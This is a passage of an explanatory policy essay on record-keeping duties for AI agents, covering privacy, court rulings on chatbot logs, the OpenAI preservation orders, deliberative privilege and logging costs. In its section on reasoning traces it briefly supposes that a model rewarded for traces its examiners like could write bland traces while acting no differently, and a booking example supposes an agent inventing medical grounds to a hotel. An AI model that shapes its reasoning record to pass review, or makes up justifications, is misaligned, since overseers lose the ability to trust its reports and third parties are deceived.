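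Discrimination can enter through each choice a company makes in building hiring software, including the outcome it trains the software to predict. For example, a police force that trains its software to predict how many arrests an officer will make will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict good relations with the community. A human manager can say they want "good workers" without defining the term, but the software cannot be trained until someone specifies the outcome.

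If the company has kept the data, the outcome and the list of facts, an outsider can check its choices. They can repeat the training to see whether the company tampered with the screener or built it carelessly. They can ask whether another reasonable outcome would have led the company to hire more women. They can change one fact about an applicant, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. Nobody can run this last test on a manager, who cannot forget the first interview and hold it again with a different applicant.

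Reading the code is unnecessary, and Kleinberg and colleagues think it would not reveal what the algorithm will do. Old business records also help. If a company says it chose punctuality as the outcome because it values punctuality most, years of performance reviews may contradict that claim. If managers can override the software, a well-regulated system will show each override.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect unless the law requires companies to store these components and make them available. Their argument for algorithms therefore also supports record-keeping duties.

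Kleinberg and colleagues' argument needs some adjustment for AI agents, because it concerns software that a company trains to make one kind of prediction. A lender's agent is more likely to run on a general-purpose model that another company trained for thousands of tasks, so the lender has no training data or single outcome to store. It can instead keep the version of the model, the instructions, the applicant's documents and whatever the agent's tools returned.

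An examiner could change a loan applicant's sex or postcode and run the case again, many times if the results vary, but only while the provider keeps the old version of the model available. A record-keeping duty on the lender alone would not cover that version, which is the part of the evidence that is easiest to lose.

### The argument from cheap recording

An agent can record its steps as it works, while a loan officer would have to stop and write them down. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that there is a default reason to make any important decision as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Under this principle, if algorithms can be more transparent than people at a reasonable cost, we should require more transparency from them unless something outweighs that reason.

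Low cost alone does not justify a record-keeping requirement. An office could film its staff all day for very little money, but few people would conclude that it must. The FAA required longer cockpit recordings because investigators kept losing evidence with two-hour ones. The low price only removed an objection.

Whether an agent must keep a record that people are excused from keeping should depend on why the law excuses them. Sometimes the record would be useful but would take a person too long to write. An agent can write it quickly, so there is a good case for requiring it to do so. If the record would be useless, the fact that an agent could produce it easily is no reason to require it. If the law is protecting people's privacy or their freedom to speak frankly, the answer depends on whether anyone has the same interest when an agent does the work.

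A loan officer would find it tedious to record the order in which they open an applicant's documents, and the record would rarely help anyone. An agent can keep the same record with almost no effort, and it could show that the agent never opened the applicant's second payslip. That seems enough reason to require the record for credit decisions. It doesn't justify requiring one from an agent that books holidays, because a receipt will settle most disputes about a hotel room.

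The case against providers in particular is stronger because they are responsible for the design. If an agent leaves no usable record of what it read, that is because of how someone built it or set it up, and they could have done it differently. Loan officers also forget what they read last spring, but no employer decided that they should.

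## The privacy of the people an agent works for

An AI agent has no privacy of its own, but a record of its work can expose the person it works for. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to Boston by Tuesday. She explains that she is having a scan at a cancer hospital, can spend only $900 because she is behind on her mortgage, and hasn't told her employer she is ill. The agent searches her calendar and email for free days, compares hotels and books the trip. A full log of the job would contain her illness, her debts, parts of her correspondence and every option she considered and dropped. If she had booked the trip herself, the airline and the hotel would know what she had bought, but nobody would have a record of her reasons.

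Privacy is the strongest ground for exempting some agents from record-keeping duties. Under the delegation argument for parity, a bank's duty to keep records should not disappear because an agent takes over the work. By the same reasoning, no duty should appear when a private person gives an agent a task she could have done herself without keeping any record. EU law already frees private users from logging duties. A compulsory log would treat people worse for using an agent, and it would most burden those who depend on one, such as someone too ill to do their own paperwork.

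Supporters also argue, plausibly but with little evidence, that people who expect a record will stop asking for help. Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that users already tell sensitive things to services that offer them no special protection in court. The log can still harm these users, because a thief or an opposing lawyer who obtains it will learn more about someone who spoke freely.

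The privacy argument is much weaker for an agent that works for a lender. The agent's log mostly exposes loan applicants, not the lender, and applicants need it to contest a refusal. Their privacy is a reason to restrict who can read the log, but it does not excuse the lender from keeping one.

### Prompts as a conversation with oneself

Many people type to an AI system as they might think aloud, drafting a resignation letter they never send or asking whether a symptom is serious. One version of the privacy argument holds that they are talking only to themselves, because the software is just an instrument. On this view, a government should no more require a record of what they type than require people to write down their thoughts. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an essay by Roth and Wexler in the Stanford Law Review Online, discusses a legal form of this view. Its proponent,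 Elizabeth Guo, compares a client who uses a chatbot before meeting a lawyer to one who makes notes on a pad.

The obvious comparison is with a diary. Robbins observes that US courts do not exempt a private journal from evidence just because it is intimate. They protect it with narrower tools, such as redaction and orders that limit who may read it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal.

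The comparison with diaries better supports the conclusion that nobody should have to preserve prompts, though a court may read the ones that survive. No law requires people to keep a diary, and they may burn their diaries if they have no reason to expect a lawsuit.

Unlike a diary entry, a prompt usually travels to a provider's servers, where the provider may keep a copy. An agent may also act on it. If someone types "cancel my neighbour's booking" to an agent instead of writing it in a diary, the neighbour may lose the booking. The sentence is then an instruction, like a note that an employer hands to an assistant. Roth and Wexler reject the notepad comparison for another reason. They argue that people use chatbots to gain expertise they lack, not just to organise their own thoughts.

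### The notebook and the extended mind

A more ambitious version of the argument comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

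Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook serves the same function as her memory, so he had the same belief before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they would not count every useful object. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether that condition was necessary.

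In 2023, Orestis Palermos proposed "mental data" as a privacy category separate from ordinary data and metadata. If the extended mind thesis is true, some of what people store on their devices is part of their minds. Reading Otto's notebook would then be closer to reading his thoughts than to searching his desk, and a law that required a copy of the notebook would require a copy of his memory.

Some of what an agent stores might meet Otto's conditions. A user with a failing memory could rely on an agent for the names of his doctors and trust it completely. But most of an agent's log would not. A user has probably never seen his agent's reasoning trace or its requests to a hotel's website, so he has not accepted them as true. He may also check the agent's suggestions before relying on them, which Otto does not do with his notebook.

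The thesis is a weaker argument for privacy when an agent acts on other people. Inga's memory of the address is her own business, but whether she pushed someone on the museum steps is not, even though her arm is part of her. If an agent is part of its user, the user personally cancelled the neighbour's booking, which strengthens the neighbour's claim to some evidence. At most, the thesis protects the information the agent stores for its user. Many philosophers would not grant even that, because they think a thing can help a mind work without being part of it.

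### No log, a sealed log or a log kept out of court

People who say that an agent's log should be private may want one of three things. Some want no log to exist. Others accept a log but want it sealed, so that only certain people can open it and only for certain reasons. Still others would allow a log but bar its use as evidence in court, which is the main effect of a legal privilege.

Keeping no log protects the user's privacy from everyone, including thieves and the provider's own staff, but it may leave a person the agent has harmed with no evidence. Some businesses can already buy this arrangement. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes a Zero Data Retention service, under which the company never logs what the customer's software sends or what the model returns. The customer can still keep its own log, but the service doesn't require it to.

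A sealed log preserves the evidence, but the user has to trust whoever holds the key. In a lawsuit covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies read conversations without users' consent. An effective seal would prevent such exposure, but a rule about courtroom evidence would not.

A privilege has less effect outside the courtroom. Roth and Wexler note that it does not stop investigators with a valid warrant from seizing records, although it can limit what they may then search. Attorney-client privilege also covers only what lawyer and client tell each other, not the underlying facts. An AI privilege modeled on it might hide the woman's reasons for going to Boston, but the hotel could still prove that her agent had booked a room.

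### Heppner, Warner and Morgan

On 10 February 2026, two US federal courts ruled on whether an opponent could see what a litigant had typed to a chatbot and reached opposite results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home found about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. The defense claimed that the documents were privileged because Heppner had included information from his lawyers, meant to use the results in talking to them, and later shared the results with them. The lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

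Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for the prosecutors. Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026), issued a week later, explains that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts, trained Claude on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

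Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, but he ruled against Heppner on that too. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as a professional helping them, and the privilege might have applied.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which shields material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had been working on his own.

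The Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, was a civil dispute in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* explains that the court treated the plaintiff's AI-assisted analysis as protected preparation for the lawsuit. The court called AI programs "tools, not persons" and found that typing the analysis into a public AI service did not forfeit the protection, because doing so did not make the material meaningfully more likely to reach the other side.

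A magistrate judge in Colorado took a similar view on 30 March in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*. That plaintiff also had no lawyer. The case is weaker support than it first appears, because the defendant had asked only for the name of the AI program, to check whether the program protected the defendant's confidential information. Roth and Wexler therefore think the judge arguably did not need to decide whether the exchanges themselves were protected.

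Sidley reconciles *Heppner* and *Warner* by noting that the Michigan plaintiff was in effect acting as their own lawyer. The result is still odd, because someone without a lawyer can keep this kind of preparation private, while someone who has a lawyer but works alone may not be able to. All three are trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow. In June, the Manhattan court also refused, in *United States v. Kim*, to let a defendant use privilege to block a warrant for ChatGPT conversations.

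These cases concern people who used a chatbot to prepare for litigation. The courts did not decide whether a user can withhold the record of what an agent did to somebody else.

### Robbins's case against an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an "AI privilege", under which talking to an AI would be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Robbins, a law professor whose essay Rakoff quotes, opposes it. Privileges are exceptions to the rule that courts may hear all relevant evidence. Robbins argues that courts recognise them only where secrecy is necessary to sustain a valuable human relationship.

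Robbins identifies four elements that the recognised privileges share and finds that conversations with chatbots have none of them. The first is a trusting relationship between people, and a chatbot has no professional licence to lose. Second, the person who hears the secret must have an enforceable duty to keep it, whereas a provider can rewrite its privacy terms. Third, the communication must serve the purpose that the privilege protects, and judges could not sort billions of wide-ranging conversations by purpose. Fourth, the public benefit must outweigh the lost evidence. When the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapy privilege, it could point to clinical consensus and similar laws in nearly every state, but no comparable evidence exists for AI.

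Robbins also objects that regulators need to see how people and models interact to check whether a system is safe, so a privilege could end up protecting the provider more than the user. A company might even pass an awkward document through a chatbot and then claim that it had become privileged.

Roth and Wexler reply that existing privilege law already protects some of these exchanges. Courts extend attorney-client privilege to outsiders whom a client needs in order to communicate with a lawyer, such as an interpreter, even if the client chose the interpreter. A client who uses a chatbot to put a confused story in order for a lawyer might pass the same test. Roth and Wexler would not protect everything a client types into a chatbot, such as a suspect's question about how to conceal a crime.

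They also argue that Rakoff misread the work-product doctrine. The federal civil rules protect material prepared for litigation "by or for another party". Taken literally, those words include the party's own notes, though one appeals court has read the rule more narrowly. They concede that Heppner might have lost anyway.

The New York City Bar Association challenges Rakoff on confidentiality by distinguishing the trained model from the provider's chat log. Even if a provider trains on a user's prompt, the model is very unlikely to repeat such rare text to another user. The main risk is the log. Anthropic, for example, may keep a consumer's conversations for up to five years unless the consumer opts out of training. But email and cloud-storage companies reserve similar rights over their customers' files, and legal ethics authorities let lawyers who take reasonable precautions use those services.

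These replies are effective against a flat rule that nothing typed to a chatbot can be confidential. But they offer little to people who are not in a legal dispute, because neither the interpreter rule nor the work-product doctrine would cover a hotel booking or a question about a lump. For such sensitive uses, Robbins proposes that legislatures limit how long providers keep conversations and what they do with them, require independent audits, and let judges decide what to release, which would in effect create a sealed log. He also proposes that government agencies using AI preserve audit trails.

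### The OpenAI log orders

The largest dispute over AI logs is about copyright. The Authors Guild and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using their writing to train its models, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now handling a dozen such cases together. The plaintiffs want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what it produces.

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In January 2025, the news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so voluntarily. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to preserve every output log it would otherwise delete, even if a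 user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most software built on OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or customers with Zero Data Retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. The privacy argument supports nearly the opposite coverage. OpenAI had to store the deleted conversations of people using ChatGPT at home, while a bank that ran its agent on the zero-retention service would have left no log with OpenAI.

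The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the news organisations had named, wherever the users were. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

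The parties fought separately over who could read the logs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered the company to produce the full sample. OpenAI (2025) objected in November, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

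Stein agreed that even conversations with no trace of the plaintiffs' works could matter, because they might support OpenAI's defence that its use of the material was fair. He considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. OpenAI cited an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. Rakoff relied on this reasoning against Heppner the following month.

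In March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The news organisations later asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools for two years. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. As of November, Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not ruled on fair use, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

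People who want no log to exist can cite this litigation as their best evidence. Most of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, yet their conversations became evidence in it. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, because a conversation may still describe someone's street, job and illness. If a law required every personal agent to keep a full log, later litigants could ask for those logs too. Such a law would also weaken Stein's point about voluntary disclosure, since users could not choose a service that kept less.

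In the same lawsuit, deleting the logs would have destroyed evidence that could help either side prove its case, and the company that would have deleted them is one of the parties.

### Data protection and the duty to keep records

European law turns much of the privacy argument into binding rules. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. In many circumstances, it must also erase a person's data on request. Record-keeping duties are in tension with these limits, because they make organisations hold data in case somebody needs it later.

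The GDPR mostly allows organisations to keep a particular record when EU or national law requires it. A legal obligation is one of the lawful grounds for processing personal data, and the right to erasure does not cover data that an organisation needs to meet such an obligation or defend a legal claim. For example, a customer cannot make a bank delete transaction records that the law requires it to keep.

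A vague duty to keep records resolves less of the conflict with privacy than a specific one. Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly leaves open which events are "relevant", so a provider cannot be sure whether the Act requires it to store every prompt in full or allows it to remove them. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs also yields to data protection law, so each law partly defers to the other.

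Because the Act's logging duties have been postponed, a company that logs its agent's work cannot yet cite them as the legal obligation that justifies the log. It needs another law or another ground, such as a legitimate interest that its users' rights do not override.

For a company subject to the GDPR, the legal obligation has to come from EU or national law, so a foreign court's order, such as one from an American judge, does not count by itself. That may be why the 2025 agreement let OpenAI stop storing European, Swiss and British conversations, although the document gives no reason.

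Even when the law requires a record, the organisation must keep it secure, limit who can see it, avoid reusing it for incompatible purposes and delete it when the required period ends. Lawmakers could therefore remove most of the conflict between record-keeping and privacy by specifying which fields a log must contain and how long the organisation must keep them.

### A booking agent's log, field by field

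The trip to Boston shows how far such a specification could separate the agent's conduct from its user's private life. Suppose the agent held rooms at three hotels, released two of them, and asked the third for a free late checkout on medical grounds. The table sorts the fields the agent's log might contain.

| Field | Example entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings made, held and cancelled | Three rooms held, two released | What the agent did to others |
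| Payments | $412 to the hotel at 9.14 pm | What the agent did to others |
| Requests to websites, including refused ones | Two failed attempts to log in to a loyalty scheme | What the agent did to others |
| Permissions and limits | May spend $900; may not buy insurance | Its authority to act |
| Agent and model version | The version running that evening | Which system acted |
| Messages sent | Request for a late checkout on medical grounds | Both its conduct and the user's health |
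| The user's request in her own words | The scan, the mortgage, the employer | Her authority for the trip, and much about her |
| Calendar entries and emails opened | Appointment letter from the hospital | Only the user and her correspondents |
| Stored profile | Medicines, passport number, preferred seat | Only the user, apart from details the agent passed on |
| Options viewed and rejected | A cheaper hostel, a later flight | Only the user |
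| Reasoning trace | A note that she wants to hide the trip from her employer | Mostly the user |

A log limited to the first five fields would let the hotel establish most of what the agent did without recording the woman's debts or employer. It could still reveal something about her health, because a room beside a cancer hospital suggests why she travelled, even if nobody keeps a record of her request.

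Private information can also become evidence in a dispute. If the hotel suspects that the agent invented the medical grounds to avoid a fee, the woman's appointment letter would settle the matter. She could choose to produce it herself, so the agent's log would not need a copy.

Her original request is harder to leave out. Suppose she wrote that she had $900 for the whole trip, but the agent recorded $900 as the limit for the hotel and spent it all there. The agent filled in the permissions field itself, so that field would show that the agent had stayed within its authority. Only her own words would prove the mistake, and they are in the same message as her diagnosis.

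## Candid deliberation, cost and too many records

Under parity, agents would have the same record-keeping duties as people, but some powerful people need not record or reveal how they reach their decisions. Jurors, judges and government officials can deliberate in some secrecy. If an agent's reasoning trace is equivalent to their discussions, strict parity might exempt the trace and require a record only of the agent's actions.

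### What jurors, judges and officials may keep to themselves

American jurors deliberate in private, without a transcript, and in criminal trials they normally announce a verdict without reasons. When someone challenges a verdict, federal courts refuse to hear jurors testify about their discussions, with narrow exceptions such as clear evidence that racial prejudice decided a juror's vote. Secrecy lets jurors speak freely and change their minds. It also protects them from the losing side afterwards and helps keep verdicts final.

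The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in a conference that no clerk or secretary attends. Any notes they take are their own property, and they can destroy them. As with juries, the privacy is meant to let a justice try out a view and drop it without having to defend it in public. Unlike jurors, the justices usually publish reasons for their decisions in the cases they hear argued.

The deliberative process privilege lets US agencies withhold documents that show officials' thinking before a decision. The Supreme Court case *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021) concerned a proposed rule on the structures that draw cooling water into industrial plants. Staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule would probably endanger protected species. Their superiors shelved the drafts, the Environmental Protection Agency changed the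 rule, and the wildlife agencies approved the new version.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court ruled against it seven to two, reasoning that officials will not speak candidly if any remark might become front-page news. The privilege does not cover a final decision or the reasons an agency gives for it.

Jurors and judges may leave no record, but the wildlife agencies had one and could refuse to release it. Asylum officers also leave a record, because they write a recommendation on each applicant they interview. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, Judge Katsas, writing for an appeals court, held that the government could withhold the deliberative parts of these recommendations.

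A private lender has neither kind of protection. Deliberative privilege does not cover its staff's emails about a loan, and Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application file. These exemptions belong to particular public roles, so strict parity would not extend them to a lender's agent. An agent that helped a judge draft an opinion would have a better claim to one, because its trace could reveal the judge's tentative views.

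The lender could still object that a loan officer's unspoken thoughts leave no record. A reasoning trace resembles those thoughts because often nobody else reads it, but a company can also store, search and copy it like a memo. The comparison with people supports both views, so the answer depends on why the law protects deliberation and whether that reason applies to an agent.

Even a generous exemption would leave much of an agent's record open. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) summarises a ruling on US Air Force records of a child abuse investigation. The Air Force could withhold questions, advice and discussion about how to proceed, but not plain facts or orders from superiors. If the same distinction applied to an agent, the documents it opened would be facts, its principal's instructions would be orders, and only its weighing of the options would count as deliberation.

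### Officials who think aloud to a chatbot

Some agencies already claim the privilege for their staff's use of AI. Harper reports in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that the US housing department withheld more than 100 documents about using AI to choose which regulations to change or remove. The department argued that the privilege covered prompts and "deliberative AI input". Harper, who campaigns against government secrecy, fears officials could hide almost any policy this way.

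Disclosure of officials' chatbot logs varies by state. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's open records office largely let the governor's administration withhold ChatGPT logs as personal working papers and internal deliberation. Cities in Washington state released thousands of pages of logs. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) found that most were mundane, such as requests to format spreadsheets or soften an email.

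The logs occasionally reveal the kind of conduct that openness laws are meant to expose. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes a request to ChatGPT from the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. The city had passed a data centre ordinance without a public hearing, and ChatGPT had written most of the ordinance.

No federal appeals court has ruled on chatbot logs, according to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* One court held that officials' automatically generated browser histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies did not use or rely on them. An AI answer that an official puts into a policy is different because the agency has relied on it. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they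 fail to create records of how they used AI.

Each of these disputes concerns a person's candour. An official who expects publication may hesitate to ask a chatbot a basic question. When an agent works through a thousand benefit claims on standing instructions, no official is thinking aloud, so this reason for secrecy mostly does not apply.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

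The best evidence on whether openness harms deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

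Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving at the time. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. With software that groups words into topics, they also measured how closely each member's subjects matched the rest of the committee's and estimated how likely the member was to voice no dissent.

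They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members spent weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy. In the discussion of policy that followed, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond to him.

In the policy discussion, members asked 29% fewer questions after the change and used 45% more numbers. But the economy had changed too, and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared more and less experienced members within the same meetings. Newcomers still had reputations to make, so publication should have affected them more. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The percentages are relative to the average before the change.

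| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Topics | More varied | Narrower |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | Up 3.5% |

Newcomers apparently prepared more and brought more evidence, but then took less part in the debate and conformed more. The dissent result is the least secure, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, and a hand-coded record of dissent from an earlier study gave no significant result. The falls in questions and statements are better evidence that debate suffered.

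Hansen and colleagues also found that topics raised by newcomers came up more often in other members' later remarks after 1993, including in Greenspan's remarks at the following meeting. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity, though they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

The study cannot isolate the effect of recording, because the committee's meetings were taped both before and after 1993. From then on, members expected the record to last and the public to read it. They might have behaved differently if the Federal Reserve had kept the transcripts under seal. The Bank of England's rate-setters try to have both private debate and a public record. They debate freely on one day and read prepared statements on another, and the Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years.

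The evidence that freedom-of-information laws make officials write less is weaker. British ministers and civil servants have often complained of this effect, but when the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the law in 2012, it could not conclude with any certainty that the effect had occurred. Researchers cannot easily measure how much officials have left unwritten. Officials may also respond by relabelling their records. Harper reports that the head of freedom of information at the US Department of Homeland Security told officials to keep signed, completed privacy assessments in "draft" status.

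### Whether to record an agent's reasoning trace

Hansen and colleagues attribute their results to members' concern for their careers. They quote a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, who said that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors less strongly. An agent has no family or next job. It also will not study the economy harder because someone may read its trace, although its developer might test it more carefully.

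Something like the conformity effect could still arise in training. If a developer rewarded a model for traces that examiners liked, the model might learn to write bland ones without acting any differently. That is a reason to keep traces out of the reward, which developers can do without deleting them.

Candour is therefore a poor reason to exempt the trace of an agent that decides loans or runs a hospital's computers. User privacy and doubts about whether traces are accurate are better reasons for caution. When an agent makes judgements about someone else's rights or safety, it seems better to treat its trace like an official's drafts than like a jury's deliberations. The deployer would keep the trace as a sealed log. For a booking agent, a record of its actions is enough.

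### The documentation paradox

A company may have a more self-interested reason to delete the trace. Suppose a lender cites low income in a refusal letter, but its agent also noted in the trace that the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood. The letter alone would protect the lender in court, but the trace could help the applicant prove discrimination.

On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Patrick Meson calls the general problem the documentation paradox. The law increasingly rewards companies that can produce records. Since January 2026, for example, a Texas law has offered a defence to companies that can show they followed a federal framework for managing AI risks. But AI tools also make records by default, and opponents can use those records against the company.

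A meeting that once produced one set of minutes may now leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, an action list and several drafts. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* warns that these can differ in their wording and in whom they credit with each statement, so an opponent may dispute which is authoritative. A company must also preserve them if they are relevant to a lawsuit. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) says that a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it under the rules for gathering evidence in lawsuits, even if the provider stores it.

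Meson proposes "records minimization by design", in which a company sets up its tools to create fewer lasting records and delete the rest by default. The company would decide in advance which output is the official record, set a deletion date for everything else, and suspend deletion when it expects a lawsuit. It would keep AI notetakers out of meetings with lawyers, and its board would check the design without rereading the output. Alternatively, a named person could approve the AI's version as the official record and let the raw material expire.

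*Epic Games v. Google* limits a company's freedom to delete records. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and Google still let employees decide whether to change it after the company had a duty to preserve evidence. The court punished Google for the lost messages. Meson concludes that a company may delete only what it has no duty to keep, must apply its policy consistently, and must stop deleting as soon as a duty to preserve evidence arises.

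That limit does little to protect an applicant who has not yet discovered an error, because the lender does not expect a lawsuit and so has no reason to suspend deletion. Where the law has a gap, Meson's approach would let the lender discard the evidence before anyone asked for it.

An exemption would also favour companies that keep poor records. In ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a model essay written for debate observes that an organisation that shortens its retention period is choosing, among other things, to have fewer records to produce. A lender that kept honest logs would give its opponents more evidence than a rival that kept none. Requiring all lenders to keep logs would remove that disadvantage, an argument for parity that companies with good logs might support.

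Meson is right that companies should not keep everything. IDM's *Why AI won't save your records program* describes how traces of one purchasing decision can end up in emails, chat messages, shared folders and phone photographs, with no authoritative record of what anyone decided or why. More data would not help if it left out the important facts. The ComplexDiscovery essay describes a log that records who approved an agent's action but not how long they looked at it, so nobody can tell whether they considered it properly. Meson's first step is to choose the official record in advance, which is another reason for legislators to specify the fields of an agent's log.

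### What storage and review would cost

Companies also object to the expense, though storing text is cheap. Suppose a lender runs 100 agents, and each completes 400 tasks a day for 250 days a year, which makes 10 million tasks a year. The record of actions for each task is about 3,000 words long (18 kilobytes). A full record, which also includes the reasoning trace and the text of the documents the agent read, is 30,000 words long (180 kilobytes).

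Suppose also that the lender keeps three copies of everything for six years, the same period that brokers keep their main ledgers, and pays $25 a month for each terabyte. Its reviewers read 250 words a minute and cost $50 an hour. All these figures are assumptions, chosen to show the relative size of the costs.

| | Actions only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| New data each year, before copying | 180 gigabytes | 1.8 terabytes |
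| Total stored after six years | 3.2 terabytes | 32 terabytes |
| Yearly storage bill by then | About $1,000 | About $10,000 |
| Cost for people to read 1% of a year's tasks | $1 million | $10 million |

Reading the records of one task in a hundred would cost about a thousand times as much as storing the records of every task. The gap would be smaller if the agents worked by looking at a screen and the lender kept 50 images of 200 kilobytes each from every task, because storing the images would cost about $540,000 a year by the sixth year.

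AI can also do much of the reading. At an assumed price of $1 for about 750,000 words, a model could read the full record of all 10 million tasks for $400,000, although people would still have to check what it flagged. Courts have begun to accept such methods. ComplexDiscovery cites a June 2026 order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which the court treated a generative AI review like older software-assisted reviews. The court declined to order further checks because nobody had shown a specific fault in the documents handed over.

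Cost is therefore a weak objection to requiring that text be stored, but a much stronger one to requiring that people read it. Nobody needs to read most records unless something goes wrong. But a lawsuit can force the lender to search its logs and check them for privileged material before handing them over, so even cheap storage can lead to a large bill later.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, quotes and trades across US stock and options markets, shows what a very large record-keeping scheme costs. Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), from a group that supports strict financial regulation, traces the database to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Stocks temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and regulators could not explain why. Like the shortage caused by a thousand shopping agents, the crash involved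 many actors, so regulators could not have explained it from any single firm's records.

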